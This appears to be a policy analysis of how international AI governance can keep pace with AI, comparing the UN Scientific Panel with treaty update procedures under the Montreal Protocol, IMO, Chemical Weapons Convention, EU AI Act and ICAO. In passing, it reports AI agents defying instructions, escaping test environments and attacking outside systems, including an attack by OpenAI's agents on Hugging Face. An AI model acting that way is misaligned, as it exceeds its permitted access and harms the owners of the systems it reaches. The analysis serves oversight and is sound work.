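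The two FrontierMath scores are not directly comparable, because they are for different tiers. Epoch AI, which runs the test, had also corrected it in June after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Still, if a model can solve nearly all of the hardest problems, 88% is probably too low a score for the easier ones. Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated in September.

Humanity's Last Exam leaves more room for improvement than GPQA Diamond, which was already close to saturation in July. Its top score rose by 37 percentage points in 16 months, or about 2.3 points a month. If that pace continued, the 45% in the July report would become about 68% by May 2027. This rough projection gives delegates some idea of how far to trust an old figure.

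The sentence about laboratory settings mattered more than any of the scores because it could have led a government to think that agents had not yet defied their instructions outside an experiment. The Panel published its brief on the real attack 72 days after the attack began. If it had published only an annual report, it would have had to wait until 2027. Thematic briefs are therefore the Panel's best way to stay current, but they do not automatically update the capability figures. The topics it proposed in July included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but no regular update on capabilities.

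The Panel's broader conclusions stayed accurate longer than its numbers. Companies still designed most of the tests of their own models, and tests soon stopped being useful. A state drafting a rule in November could rely on those findings, but a legal threshold based on the FrontierMath score would already have needed revision.

### Did states act on the evidence?

Climate policy offers a much longer record than AI. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a framework treaty on climate change in 1992. Its second assessment came out in 1995, two years before the Kyoto Protocol, and it completed its fifth in 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement. The assessments may well have helped states reach these agreements, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. Emissions might have risen further without the IPCC,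 but governments had the evidence long before they were willing to bear the cost of acting on it.

Even line-by-line approval does not ensure that governments will stand by a report. In 2015 states asked the IPCC to study the effects of 1.5°C of global warming, and in October 2018 they approved the summary of its report. Two months later, at a climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the findings, although none of them had blocked the summary. The UN Scientific Panel may therefore lose less than it seems by not having governments approve its reports.

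Governments also had an early warning about AI agents. At a summit session on the International AI Safety Report in February 2026, Bengio was asked what had changed since the previous year, and he pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work for long periods, use login credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Less than five months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Better evidence in February might have made the warning more precise, but governments and companies had already been warned of the general danger.

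The first Global Dialogue was a poor test of whether the Panel's evidence leads to action. Delegates received the July report five days before they met, and they could not have adopted binding rules whatever it contained. In September, Finlay (2026), who had co-led the Dialogue's work on safety, argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the means of addressing the risks were already available and that the roadmap was "already in our hands".

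Political attention to AI increased that month, with 135 countries mentioning it in their General Assembly speeches, up from about 50 in 2025. But in an interview in Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, linked the growing concern to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites. The Panel's brief probably came too late to influence most of the speeches, because it appeared just as the leaders were gathering.

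The UN and Barbados then held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He had told them 145 days earlier not to wait. The summit was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

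Some of the proposals matched gaps that the Panel had identified. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted states to make their safety assessments comparable, share lessons from serious incidents and learn to test AI in local conditions. Many states would need help with this. Gill told the press that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

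So far, states have responded with speeches, meetings and plans for a voluntary framework. Five months is too short to call the Panel a failure, since the first climate treaty came about two years after the IPCC's first report. But Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, does not seem to think governments are short of evidence. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, he said the analysis was in good shape and that action now had to catch up.

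The Panel could do more to speed up decisions that are delayed by uncertainty about facts. If states agreed to report escaped agents, for example, they would still need to decide which events are serious enough to report. Experts could help far more with that than with whether the United States and China should slow their companies down.

### Who sits on the Panel

The Panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two each. This spread makes it hard for any one government to dominate, but it does not reflect where companies and universities develop AI. American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models counted in 2025, while Americans hold 5% of the Panel's seats.

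Some critics worry more about companies' influence on the Panel than about governments'. Four members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the Panel also has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed.

Excluding everyone with a link to industry would remove many of the people who understand frontier models, since private companies develop most of these models. The July report criticises the concentration of AI in a few firms and the lack of independent testing. This is some evidence against company influence, though a conflict of interest can also affect which subjects a report leaves out. The Panel could reduce this concern by publishing members' interests and having members step aside when it assesses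 their employers or funders.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects that the Panel's questions are political because its experts have to decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity. McNeil adds that they warn about the power of a few companies while favouring a wide spread of AI that depends on those companies' investment. This is a fair criticism of the Panel's claim to be "strictly scientific". But any panel has to choose its questions, and involving governments in the choice, as the IPCC does, would not make the choice less political.

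### Duplication and access to data

Bengio helps to lead both AI assessments, so it is reasonable to ask why the world needs two. The UN Scientific Panel also cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. Governments should therefore not count agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

The Panel replies that other assessments are limited by region, subject or a lack of continuity, and that it is the only standing UN body with a mandate for regular scientific assessments of AI. It also covers subjects such as farming and the treatment of smaller languages, which matter to many countries that will never build a frontier model. Its main advantage may be political, because every UN member could vote on its experts, while only about 30 governments nominate advisers to the other report.

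Access to data is a more serious problem, because the Panel cannot require a company to hand over test results or internal logs. The July report's account of Anthropic's Mythos model relies heavily on Anthropic's own publications. Mozilla's experience with Firefox provides only a partial check, since it covers one use of the model. The brief on Hugging Face likewise drew on an incident about which OpenAI held most of the evidence.

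The Panel acknowledges this weakness: assurance of safety, it writes, "largely depends on developer goodwill". It can identify missing information and compare what companies disclose, but only governments can make disclosure compulsory. The United States and China could use their own laws to require it of most frontier developers, without waiting for UN consensus. The Panel could then examine warning signs like those OpenAI missed before July, instead of waiting for a company to publish its account of an attack.

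## Mandates that can be updated without a new treaty

The UN Scientific Panel can report that a test of AI models has stopped being useful, but it cannot remove that test from an agreement between states. If governments had to renegotiate the whole agreement to remove it, the Panel's speed would help little. An adaptive mandate is an agreement or mandate with a built-in procedure meant to let its content change without renegotiating the whole.

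States use four main devices for this purpose. They differ most in what happens if governments do nothing.

| Device | How it works | If states do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The parties meet on a set date to consider whether the agreement still works | The old text stays |
| Amendment of annexes | The parties change a technical list by an easier procedure than the one for the main text | The old list stays |
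| Tacit acceptance | A change binds states on a set date unless enough of them object | The change takes effect |
| Expiry unless renewed | A rule or body ends on a set date unless states extend it | The rule or body ends |

This default matters a great deal when one state can block a decision. If a rule is only subject to review, that state can keep it in place after it is outdated, but if the rule has an expiry date, the state can end it even when everyone else values it. In March 2024, 13 of the Security Council's 15 members voted to renew the mandate of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. Russia vetoed the renewal, and the mandate ended a month later. Expiry dates therefore suit experimental rules better than protections that most states expect to need for a long time.

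### Faster cuts under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Its parties have repeatedly tightened the limits without having to ratify anything.

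*Article 6*, a page from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), reproduces the rule that the parties must assess their limits at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment, they convene expert panels, which then have a year to report. One of these, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, was formed in 1990 from two earlier panels, according to UNEP. It studies whether industry has workable substitutes for a chemical and what they would cost.

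The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets its parties "adjust" its limits under Article 2. They must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, and they must try for consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, normally six months after the UN notifies them. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a state that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

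The voting rule originally favoured big consumers more. The two thirds had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, until an amendment reproduced by UNEP replaced that condition with the two majorities.

A 1990 meeting in London shows how much time the procedure can save. The parties adopted adjustments on 29 June, which took effect just over eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), part of an American compendium of treaties. At the same meeting, they adopted an amendment adding new chemicals. Because governments had to ratify it, the amendment took effect only in August 1992, after 25 months, and then bound only the states that had ratified it.

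Later adjustments were about as quick. Those adopted in November 1992 took ten months to take effect, based on the date in the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, and most of those adopted in December 1995 took eight, based on the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). With the six months' notice before adoption, they took 14 to 16 months from proposal to effect.

The 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The 1990 adjustments required them to end it by 2000, and the 1992 adjustments moved that date forward to 1996. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, five of them between 1990 and 1999, when the science and the substitutes were changing fastest.

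### Silence as consent in shipping law

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted tacit acceptance because its earlier method had failed. Under its older conventions, an amendment usually took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. That threshold became harder to reach as more states joined. For example, if a convention had entered into force with 15 parties and later had 90, an amendment would need 60 acceptances, four times as many as the convention itself had needed.

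States adopted six amendments to the 1960 convention on safety of life at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*. In 1974 states adopted a new convention that incorporated all six.

The 1974 convention reversed the default, so that a technical amendment enters into force unless enough parties object. After IMO members adopt an amendment, the parties have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if the IMO's safety committee sets one. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting states own at least half of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. An amendment that enters into force does not bind a state that has objected to it. IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

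However, tacit acceptance shortens only the last stage, because states must first agree on what to adopt. IMO members began studying rules for crewless ships in 2017. Under the timetable they agreed on in 2025, a binding code would take effect in 2032.

### The first change to the chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states have to declare and what inspectors can check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few uses other than as weapons. The schedules did not change for more than two decades after the convention entered into force in 1997.

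In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The same agent later killed a woman in nearby Amesbury who had sprayed herself from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. At the time, the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals did not list any Novichok.

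An amendment to the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention passes only if a majority of all parties vote for it and none vote against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Article XV allows a much easier route for changes to the schedules, which list the controlled chemicals. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) evaluates a proposed change within 60 days, and the OPCW's Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days. If no state objects in the next 90 days, the recommendation stands. A single objection sends the proposal to the annual conference of all parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified.

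The table follows the main proposal, with dates from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichoks | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | The OPCW's head issues an evaluation | 59 |
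| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends approval | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the change | 407 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change enters into force | 600 |

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) gives the date of Russia's objection. Without an objection, the change could have taken effect after about 360 days, so the objection added roughly eight months. Arms Control Today (2019) reported that Russia called the proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view".

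Russia had its own proposal, which covered five groups of chemicals. The Council rejected it, largely because OPCW staff had concluded that one group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) recount in *Updating the CWC* that Russia tried to merge the two proposals and that the Western sponsors refused. In September 2019 Russia dropped the disputed group, and the conference then adopted both proposals by consensus. Russia's proposal included chemicals that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War, which may have made the result easier for Moscow to accept.

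Secrecy, more than the procedure, kept the list out of date. Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s, but Costanzi and Koblentz explain that these governments kept quiet to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid advertising the weapons. When the OPCW's scientific advisers considered Novichoks in 2011, they had no information they could verify. The problem took more than twenty years to reach the agenda, and updating the list then took less than two.

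In August 2020, less than three months after the new list took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that no schedule covered. According to Kelle, its structure combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals. Using it was still illegal under the convention's general ban. An AI agreement would need a similar general duty, so that some obligations still apply to a model that differs slightly from the ones on a list.

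The long notice period also let states avoid declaring facilities by dismantling them before the change took effect. In April 2018, Russia had announced the demolition of a research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks were first developed. An AI company could likewise use a notice period to finish training a model before new duties applied.

### The same times in AI doublings

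The UN Scientific Panel puts the doubling time for AI task length at four to seven months, so dividing each of the periods above by seven and by four months gives the lower and upper number of doublings.

| Process | Months | Doublings if d = 7 | Doublings if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustments of 1990, adoption to effect | 8.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| The same with the minimum notice period | 14.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
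| Montreal amendment of 1990, adoption to effect | 25 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| IMO tacit acceptance | 18–24 | 2.6–3.4 | 4.5–6.0 |
| Chemical schedules, proposal to effect | 19.7 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| The same without an objection | 11.8 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Chemical schedules, Salisbury attack to effect | 27.1 | 3.9 | 6.8 |

During a process as long as the chemical one, the length of tasks AI can complete could grow from one hour to about 7 hours at the slower rate, or 30 at the faster. Whether such a process is too slow depends on what states are updating. They could have replaced GPQA Diamond in time, but scores on the cybersecurity test CyberGym rose so quickly that a 20-month procedure would have finished long after the test had lost much of its value.

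### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

All three procedures relied on a binding treaty that states had already joined, so an update only changed the details of a duty that governments had accepted. The UN has no such treaty on AI, and Chesterman describes the international response as overwhelmingly non-binding. He thinks the main gap is the lack of red lines against AI that people could not control or contain, and he would add rules that keep each system's actions attributable to a person, company or state. Either could be the basis of a treaty, but states would have to negotiate it first, and an update clause would not speed up that negotiation.

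The procedures also dealt with narrow technical matters, and some questions about AI are similarly narrow, such as which tests a developer must run. But AI models have far more legitimate uses than the chemicals on Schedule 1, so adding a type of model to a list could impose costs on many businesses. Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, is sceptical of bans on AI techniques, partly because the techniques have both civilian and military uses. He would focus on capabilities instead. That would narrow the subject, but governments would still disagree about which capabilities justify a restriction.

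The largest difference is in measurement. Under the Montreal Protocol, a government multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which compares the damage it does with that of a common CFC, and adds up the results:

**Calculated level = (tonnes₁ × potential₁) + (tonnes₂ × potential₂) + …**

A tonne of a chemical with a potential of 0.6 therefore counts as 600 kilograms. If scientists revise a potential, the parties can adjust the number without changing the formula. AI capability has no comparable unit. Training compute is easy to count, but it is no longer a reliable guide to capability.

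Frontier AI comes closer to meeting the last condition, expert advice that states accept. States need not accept the advice completely. Russia contested the science on Novichoks but still dropped the group of chemicals that OPCW staff had rejected. The UN Scientific Panel has broad support, but not from the United States. The OPCW's experts, by contrast, worked for an organisation that both Russia and the United States had joined.

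### A threshold the European Commission can change

The European Union's AI Act already has a rule for frontier AI that can be updated as the technology changes. The European Commission can change the Act's training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by a delegated act, a binding measure that it adopts under powers granted by a law. It can also add benchmarks and indicators.

The Commission first consults experts from the member states. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect in all 27 countries without ratification. At the Panel's rates, three to six months is about 0.4 to 1.5 doublings, not counting the time the Commission needs to prepare the act.

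This arrangement combines several of the four devices. Silence counts as consent, as it does in the IMO. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power earlier.

The UN could copy the EU's timetable more easily than the authority behind it. EU members have accepted that common institutions can make laws for them and that a court can strike those laws down. Even so, EU treaties limit delegated acts to the "non-essential" parts of a law. The Commission can change which models the AI Act presumes to pose a systemic risk, but it cannot use this power to create a licensing system for them.

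### What a UN version could update

An AI agreement could put at least three kinds of detail in an annex.

| Content | Example of an update | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Require stronger safeguards for models that can break into a well-defended network unaided | The result depends on the tools and scoring method |
| Lists of evaluations | Replace a saturated test with a harder one | The new test may measure something different |
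| Reporting triggers | Add agents that contact outside systems without permission, or shorten the deadline for reports | Governments may never learn of an incident that a company misses or hides |

Reporting triggers are the most promising place to start because they would depend on whether an agent had left its test environment and whose systems it had reached, so states would not need to agree on how capable a model is. After Chernobyl, a similarly narrow duty to report was ready in five months.

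States would also have to decide how much weight each state's objection carries. Under the IMO's tonnage rule, governments with large fleets can together block a change, and Montreal's original voting rule gave similar weight to large consumers. If an AI agreement weighted objections by computing power, the United States could probably block changes alone, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the country hosted about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch had counted. Counting each state equally would avoid this, but a rule adopted over US opposition might have little effect on most frontier developers. The double majority in the Montreal Protocol suggests a compromise in which a change would need support both from states that host frontier developers and from the rest.

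### Objections to built-in flexibility

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement whose future content they cannot know. Even an established procedure can meet resistance once the stakes rise. In October 2025, under heavy American pressure, IMO members voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year a decision on charging ships for greenhouse gas emissions. The United States had also wanted the measure to require explicit acceptance, which would have removed the advantage of the IMO's usual procedure.

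States have dealt with this concern by limiting what the quick route can change. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, but adding a new one takes an amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure cannot be used to change the rules for challenge inspections, which one state can demand on another's territory. An AI agreement could likewise let states update a list of tests quickly but require full consent for any power to inspect a company's computers. This would make the agreement easier to join, but decisions on the most contested questions would be as slow as before.

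A flexible rule can also be weakened. The European Commission could use a delegated act to raise the compute threshold as well as lower it, and a company that disliked a duty could lobby for a higher threshold instead of openly opposing the law. Rigid wording does not prevent this kind of weakening, since the EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties by passing another law. States could let changes that tighten a rule take the quick route and require a full amendment to loosen it. But this would also make mistakes hard to correct, and a compute threshold may need to rise as computing gets cheaper. It would be more sensible to require a full amendment only to weaken the duty to test or report, and to let the numbers be raised or lowered quickly.

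Some review clauses are also too slow to be adaptive. The Global Mechanism's five-year cycle spans 9 to 15 doublings at the Panel's rates, and its review conference may end without agreement. The Montreal Protocol requires an assessment at least every four years, which alone would be little better, but its parties meet every year and can act between assessments. They adjusted the limits in both 1990 and 1992. The Global Mechanism also meets annually, so states could update an annex at any plenary and keep the five-yearly conference for larger questions. They could also agree in advance on events that would start the update procedure immediately, such as the saturation of a listed test or an AI agent's attack on systems in another country.

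## Delegating technical detail to expert bodies

Even when states can amend an annex quickly, someone has to write the amendment. Diplomats who meet for two weeks a year are poorly placed to choose a test for AI agents or decide which score should cause alarm. They can instead set a policy's aims and limits and delegate the detail to a body with technical staff.

How much power states hand over varies a great deal.

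| What the body does | Example | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | The Montreal Protocol's technology panel; the UN Scientific Panel | Governments, which can ignore the advice |
| Sets standards | Committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Users, who can ignore a standard unless a law or contract requires it |
| Decides | The Radio Regulations Board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which hears appeals over the registration of radio frequencies | The Board, unless a world conference of states overturns it |

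A purely advisory body saves states research, but they still have to make every decision themselves.

### How aviation changes its standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has delegated technical work since the 1940s. It manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects ranging from runway lights to pilots' licences. The Polish Civil Aviation Authority describes how a change reaches a vote, and *ICAO Amendment Process* explains what happens after the vote.

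1. A state or an ICAO body proposes a change. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, some ideas come from accident investigations.
2. The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, examines the proposal and can set up a working group. Most members of such groups are specialists from governments and industry.
3. After a preliminary review, states and international organisations comment on the draft.
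4. The Commission carries out a final review and recommends the text to the ICAO Council.
5. The Council, which consists of 36 states, adopts the change by a two-thirds vote, normally in March.
6. All member states then have until four months after the end of the Council session to disapprove. The change fails only if more than half of them do.
7. The change starts to apply, usually in November. A state that does not intend to follow it must tell ICAO how its own practice will differ.

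In aviation, as in shipping, silence counts as consent, but a state that objects to a standard can file a difference while the others go ahead. However, under the 1944 Chicago Convention, other countries have to recognise the certificates it issues to aircraft and pilots only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a state falls too far short, its airlines may be unable to fly abroad.

The commissioners are also more independent than diplomats. States nominate them and the Council appoints them, but ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* explains that they do not represent any country. They normally meet for three nine-week sessions a year, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, a page from the air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA.

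Even so, ICAO says that a change typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption. Urgent changes are only somewhat quicker. In November 2015, 20 months after Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared, the Council adopted a standard for tracking airliners every 15 minutes. The standard did not apply until November 2018, which gave airlines time to prepare.

Delegation has done more to increase the number of changes ICAO can handle than to speed up each one. Specialists can work on many changes at once, and no parliament has to ratify them. That would help with AI, where states may need to replace several tests in the same year, but a two-year procedure would still be too slow for a test that stops being useful within a year.

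### What exists for AI

Governments already have their own technical bodies. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both governments have since renamed theirs. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. These institutes test models for dangerous capabilities and study how to make safeguards work. Their role is advisory, and the British one has no power to stop a release.

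An international network of such institutes began work in November 2024 with ten members: nine countries, not including China, and the European Union. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) credits the United States with promoting the network and taking part in joint tests of frontier models. The report, written for the China-based World Internet Conference, proposes a framework centred on the UN instead.

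Its members published three rounds of joint tests in about eight months, up to July 2025. In the first round, American, British and Singaporean staff tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. States should want specialists to solve problems like this before a test score appears in an agreement.

The EU went further and had experts write detailed guidance for a binding law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it gives little detail on how. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted a code of practice to supply that detail, with comments from more than 1,000 participants. They held their first plenary on 30 September 2024 and published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

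The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines. A developer has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. States negotiating a treaty could spend months arguing over these deadlines.

The code is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

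Standards committees work more slowly. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. Its best-known AI standard, published in December 2023 with a sister organisation, sets out how a company should assign responsibilities and manage AI risks. It names no particular model or test, so it should go out of date slowly, but a regulator cannot use it to determine whether a given agent is safe.

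The table converts these times into doublings of AI task length, using the UN Scientific Panel's range of four to seven months.

| Process | Months | Doublings if d = 7 | Doublings if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of joint tests by the institutes | 8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| EU code of practice, first plenary to final text | 9 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| ICAO standard, proposal to adoption | 24 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
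| ISO standard, proposal to publication | 36 | 5.1 | 9.0 |

### When the experts are late

The EU's other attempt at delegation under the AI Act went badly. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI, such as systems that sort job applications or help run medical devices. The standards were due by the end of April 2025 but were still unfinished that November, 30 months after the request, when the Commission proposed postponing the duties that depended on them.

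The resulting law, known as the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. It postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The standards are voluntary, so companies could legally have complied without them. But a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the law, and without one it would have had to guess what regulators would accept. The reasons for the delay were also partly non-technical. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause.

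Both projects came under the same law, yet the code took nine months and the standards more than three times as long. Part of the reason is that the code's chairs listened to everyone and then wrote the text themselves. In the standards bodies, national delegations and volunteers, many of them from industry, seek broad agreement on each draft before a vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to make up time by allowing some drafts to skip the final vote. The standards were also a bigger task because they covered many kinds of product, so the comparison does not prove that a small drafting group is always faster.

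The late standards did not delay the rules for frontier models, because those relied on the code of practice. States that delegate should still decide in advance what happens if the experts miss their deadline. The AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own common specifications if the requested standards are late, but the EU instead passed another law to postpone the duties.

### The thematic groups of the Global Mechanism

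The UN's own attempt to delegate in cyber security is far more modest. The Global Mechanism has two thematic groups, which are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. UNODA describes the first as a policy group that will address specific security challenges "with the participation of, inter alia, technical experts and other stakeholders". The second deals with capacity-building.

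UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) lists the subjects the groups now have. The first group's subject is emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure, and the second's is the basic capacities that states need to protect that infrastructure. Both subjects are broad enough to include AI agents. On 16 November, three weeks before the meeting, the chair sent delegations a letter on the pool of experts and the guiding questions.

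States have argued since March about who should lead the groups. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* explains that the choice matters because the leaders steer the discussion, shape the agenda and pass recommendations to the plenary. The chair wanted to appoint two leaders for each group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, while Russia and its supporters insisted on consensus. The United States and Australia were among the states that backed the chair, according to CADE's *UN ICT security forum discusses procedures amid disagreement over facilitator roles*.

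On 29 June she went ahead and named officials from Australia and Egypt to lead the first group and from Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the second. At the July plenary, Nicaragua read out a statement in which eight states, including China, Iran and Russia, dissociated themselves from the procedure and refused to treat it as a precedent, according to the United Nations transcript. Iran also had a substantive objection. It recalled that an early draft of the Mechanism's rules had let the chair appoint these leaders, and that negotiators had removed the provision because states did not agree on it.

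Supporters answered that chairs routinely make such appointments at the UN. Without the appointments, the groups might have had no leaders in December. But the eight states can still block whatever the groups produce once it reaches the plenary. Russia has said it will not regard any report by the groups' leaders as legitimate unless all states approve it, and Iran has reservations about letting the leaders write even a factual summary.

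### Who may brief the diplomats

Outside experts face a similar dispute. Of the 92 organisations that applied to attend the Mechanism's formal meetings in its first accreditation round, 50 did not get in because at least one state objected. A speaker for youth organisations gave a higher number in July. Russia alone objected to 43. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) points out that the objecting state need not give a reason and that the organisation cannot formally appeal.

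The blocked organisations included the EU Institute for Security Studies and a research centre at the University of Łódź in Poland. The American delegate, whose government had not objected to any organisation, compared the result to an agricultural convention without farmers. Britain said that six of the organisations had taken part in the previous UN talks.

Russia replied that the rules, which all states had accepted, allow any state to refuse an applicant. It accused the organisations it had blocked of baselessly blaming states for cyberattacks, or of spreading propaganda. Estonia answered that criticism of a state's conduct is not propaganda. Russia also complained that other states had blocked Russian applicants. Estonia, acting for the EU, had objected to the Russian security company Positive Technologies, which is under EU sanctions, and had published its reasons. Both sides use the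 veto for political ends, but Estonia's written objection is much easier to examine than 43 unexplained ones.

States disagree about whether these vetoes also apply in December. Canada, Britain and others say accreditation covers only formal meetings, so a blocked organisation can still join the thematic groups. Iran and Russia want all outside speakers to come from the accredited list. China told the United Nations plenary that an informal meeting is "not a blank check" for abandoning consensus.

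China fears that if the groups work under looser rules, states will not trust the results and the groups will become little more than a workshop. Since any state can block a recommendation in the plenary, inviting experts whom Russia has rejected will not by itself bring agreement closer. But it could leave other delegations better informed, as New Zealand and Kiribati argued when they said they depend on outside expertise.

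### Why consensus makes delegation difficult

The comparison with aviation shows how little the Mechanism has delegated.

| | ICAO | Thematic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time in session each year | 27 weeks for the Commission | One week |
| Who does the technical work | Independent commissioners and specialists | State delegates, with briefings from experts |
| Who adopts the result | The Council, by two thirds | The plenary, by consensus |
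| What one unwilling state can do | Follow its own practice and say so | Block the text for everyone |

Delegation normally saves time because states negotiate the terms once and then let specialists work. In the Global Mechanism on ICTs, several governments also want consensus on leaders, topics, speakers and reports, which could turn one request for technical advice into four negotiations. Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) warns that requiring unanimity throughout would slow progress and dilute ambition.

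A veto over the Mechanism's guidance is harder to justify than a veto over a treaty, because the guidance would be voluntary. A state that disliked a template for reporting escaped AI agents could decline to use it. Governments still resist voluntary guidance because other states can cite it against them once it is agreed. A right to file a difference, as in aviation, would partly address that concern by letting an unwilling state record its disagreement without blocking the others. States would need consensus only once, to set up this arrangement.

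The right to differ would weaken binding rules for frontier AI more than it weakens aviation rules. If the United States or China opted out, the rules would not cover many of the leading developers. Aviation can tolerate differences because an airline needs permission to land abroad. Governments could set similar conditions for access to their markets, as the EU does, but that would not stop an AI agent in a test environment from attacking a foreign server.

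### Company data, political choices and missing experts

Expert bodies are less independent when they rely on the companies they assess for information. Most AI institutes test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and the EU code lets each company define the levels of risk it considers acceptable. Aviation specialists also come partly from industry, but they can draw on official accident investigations, which do not depend on an airline's voluntary cooperation. Governments could create the same kind of evidence for AI. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, and it gained the power to enforce these provisions in August 2026.

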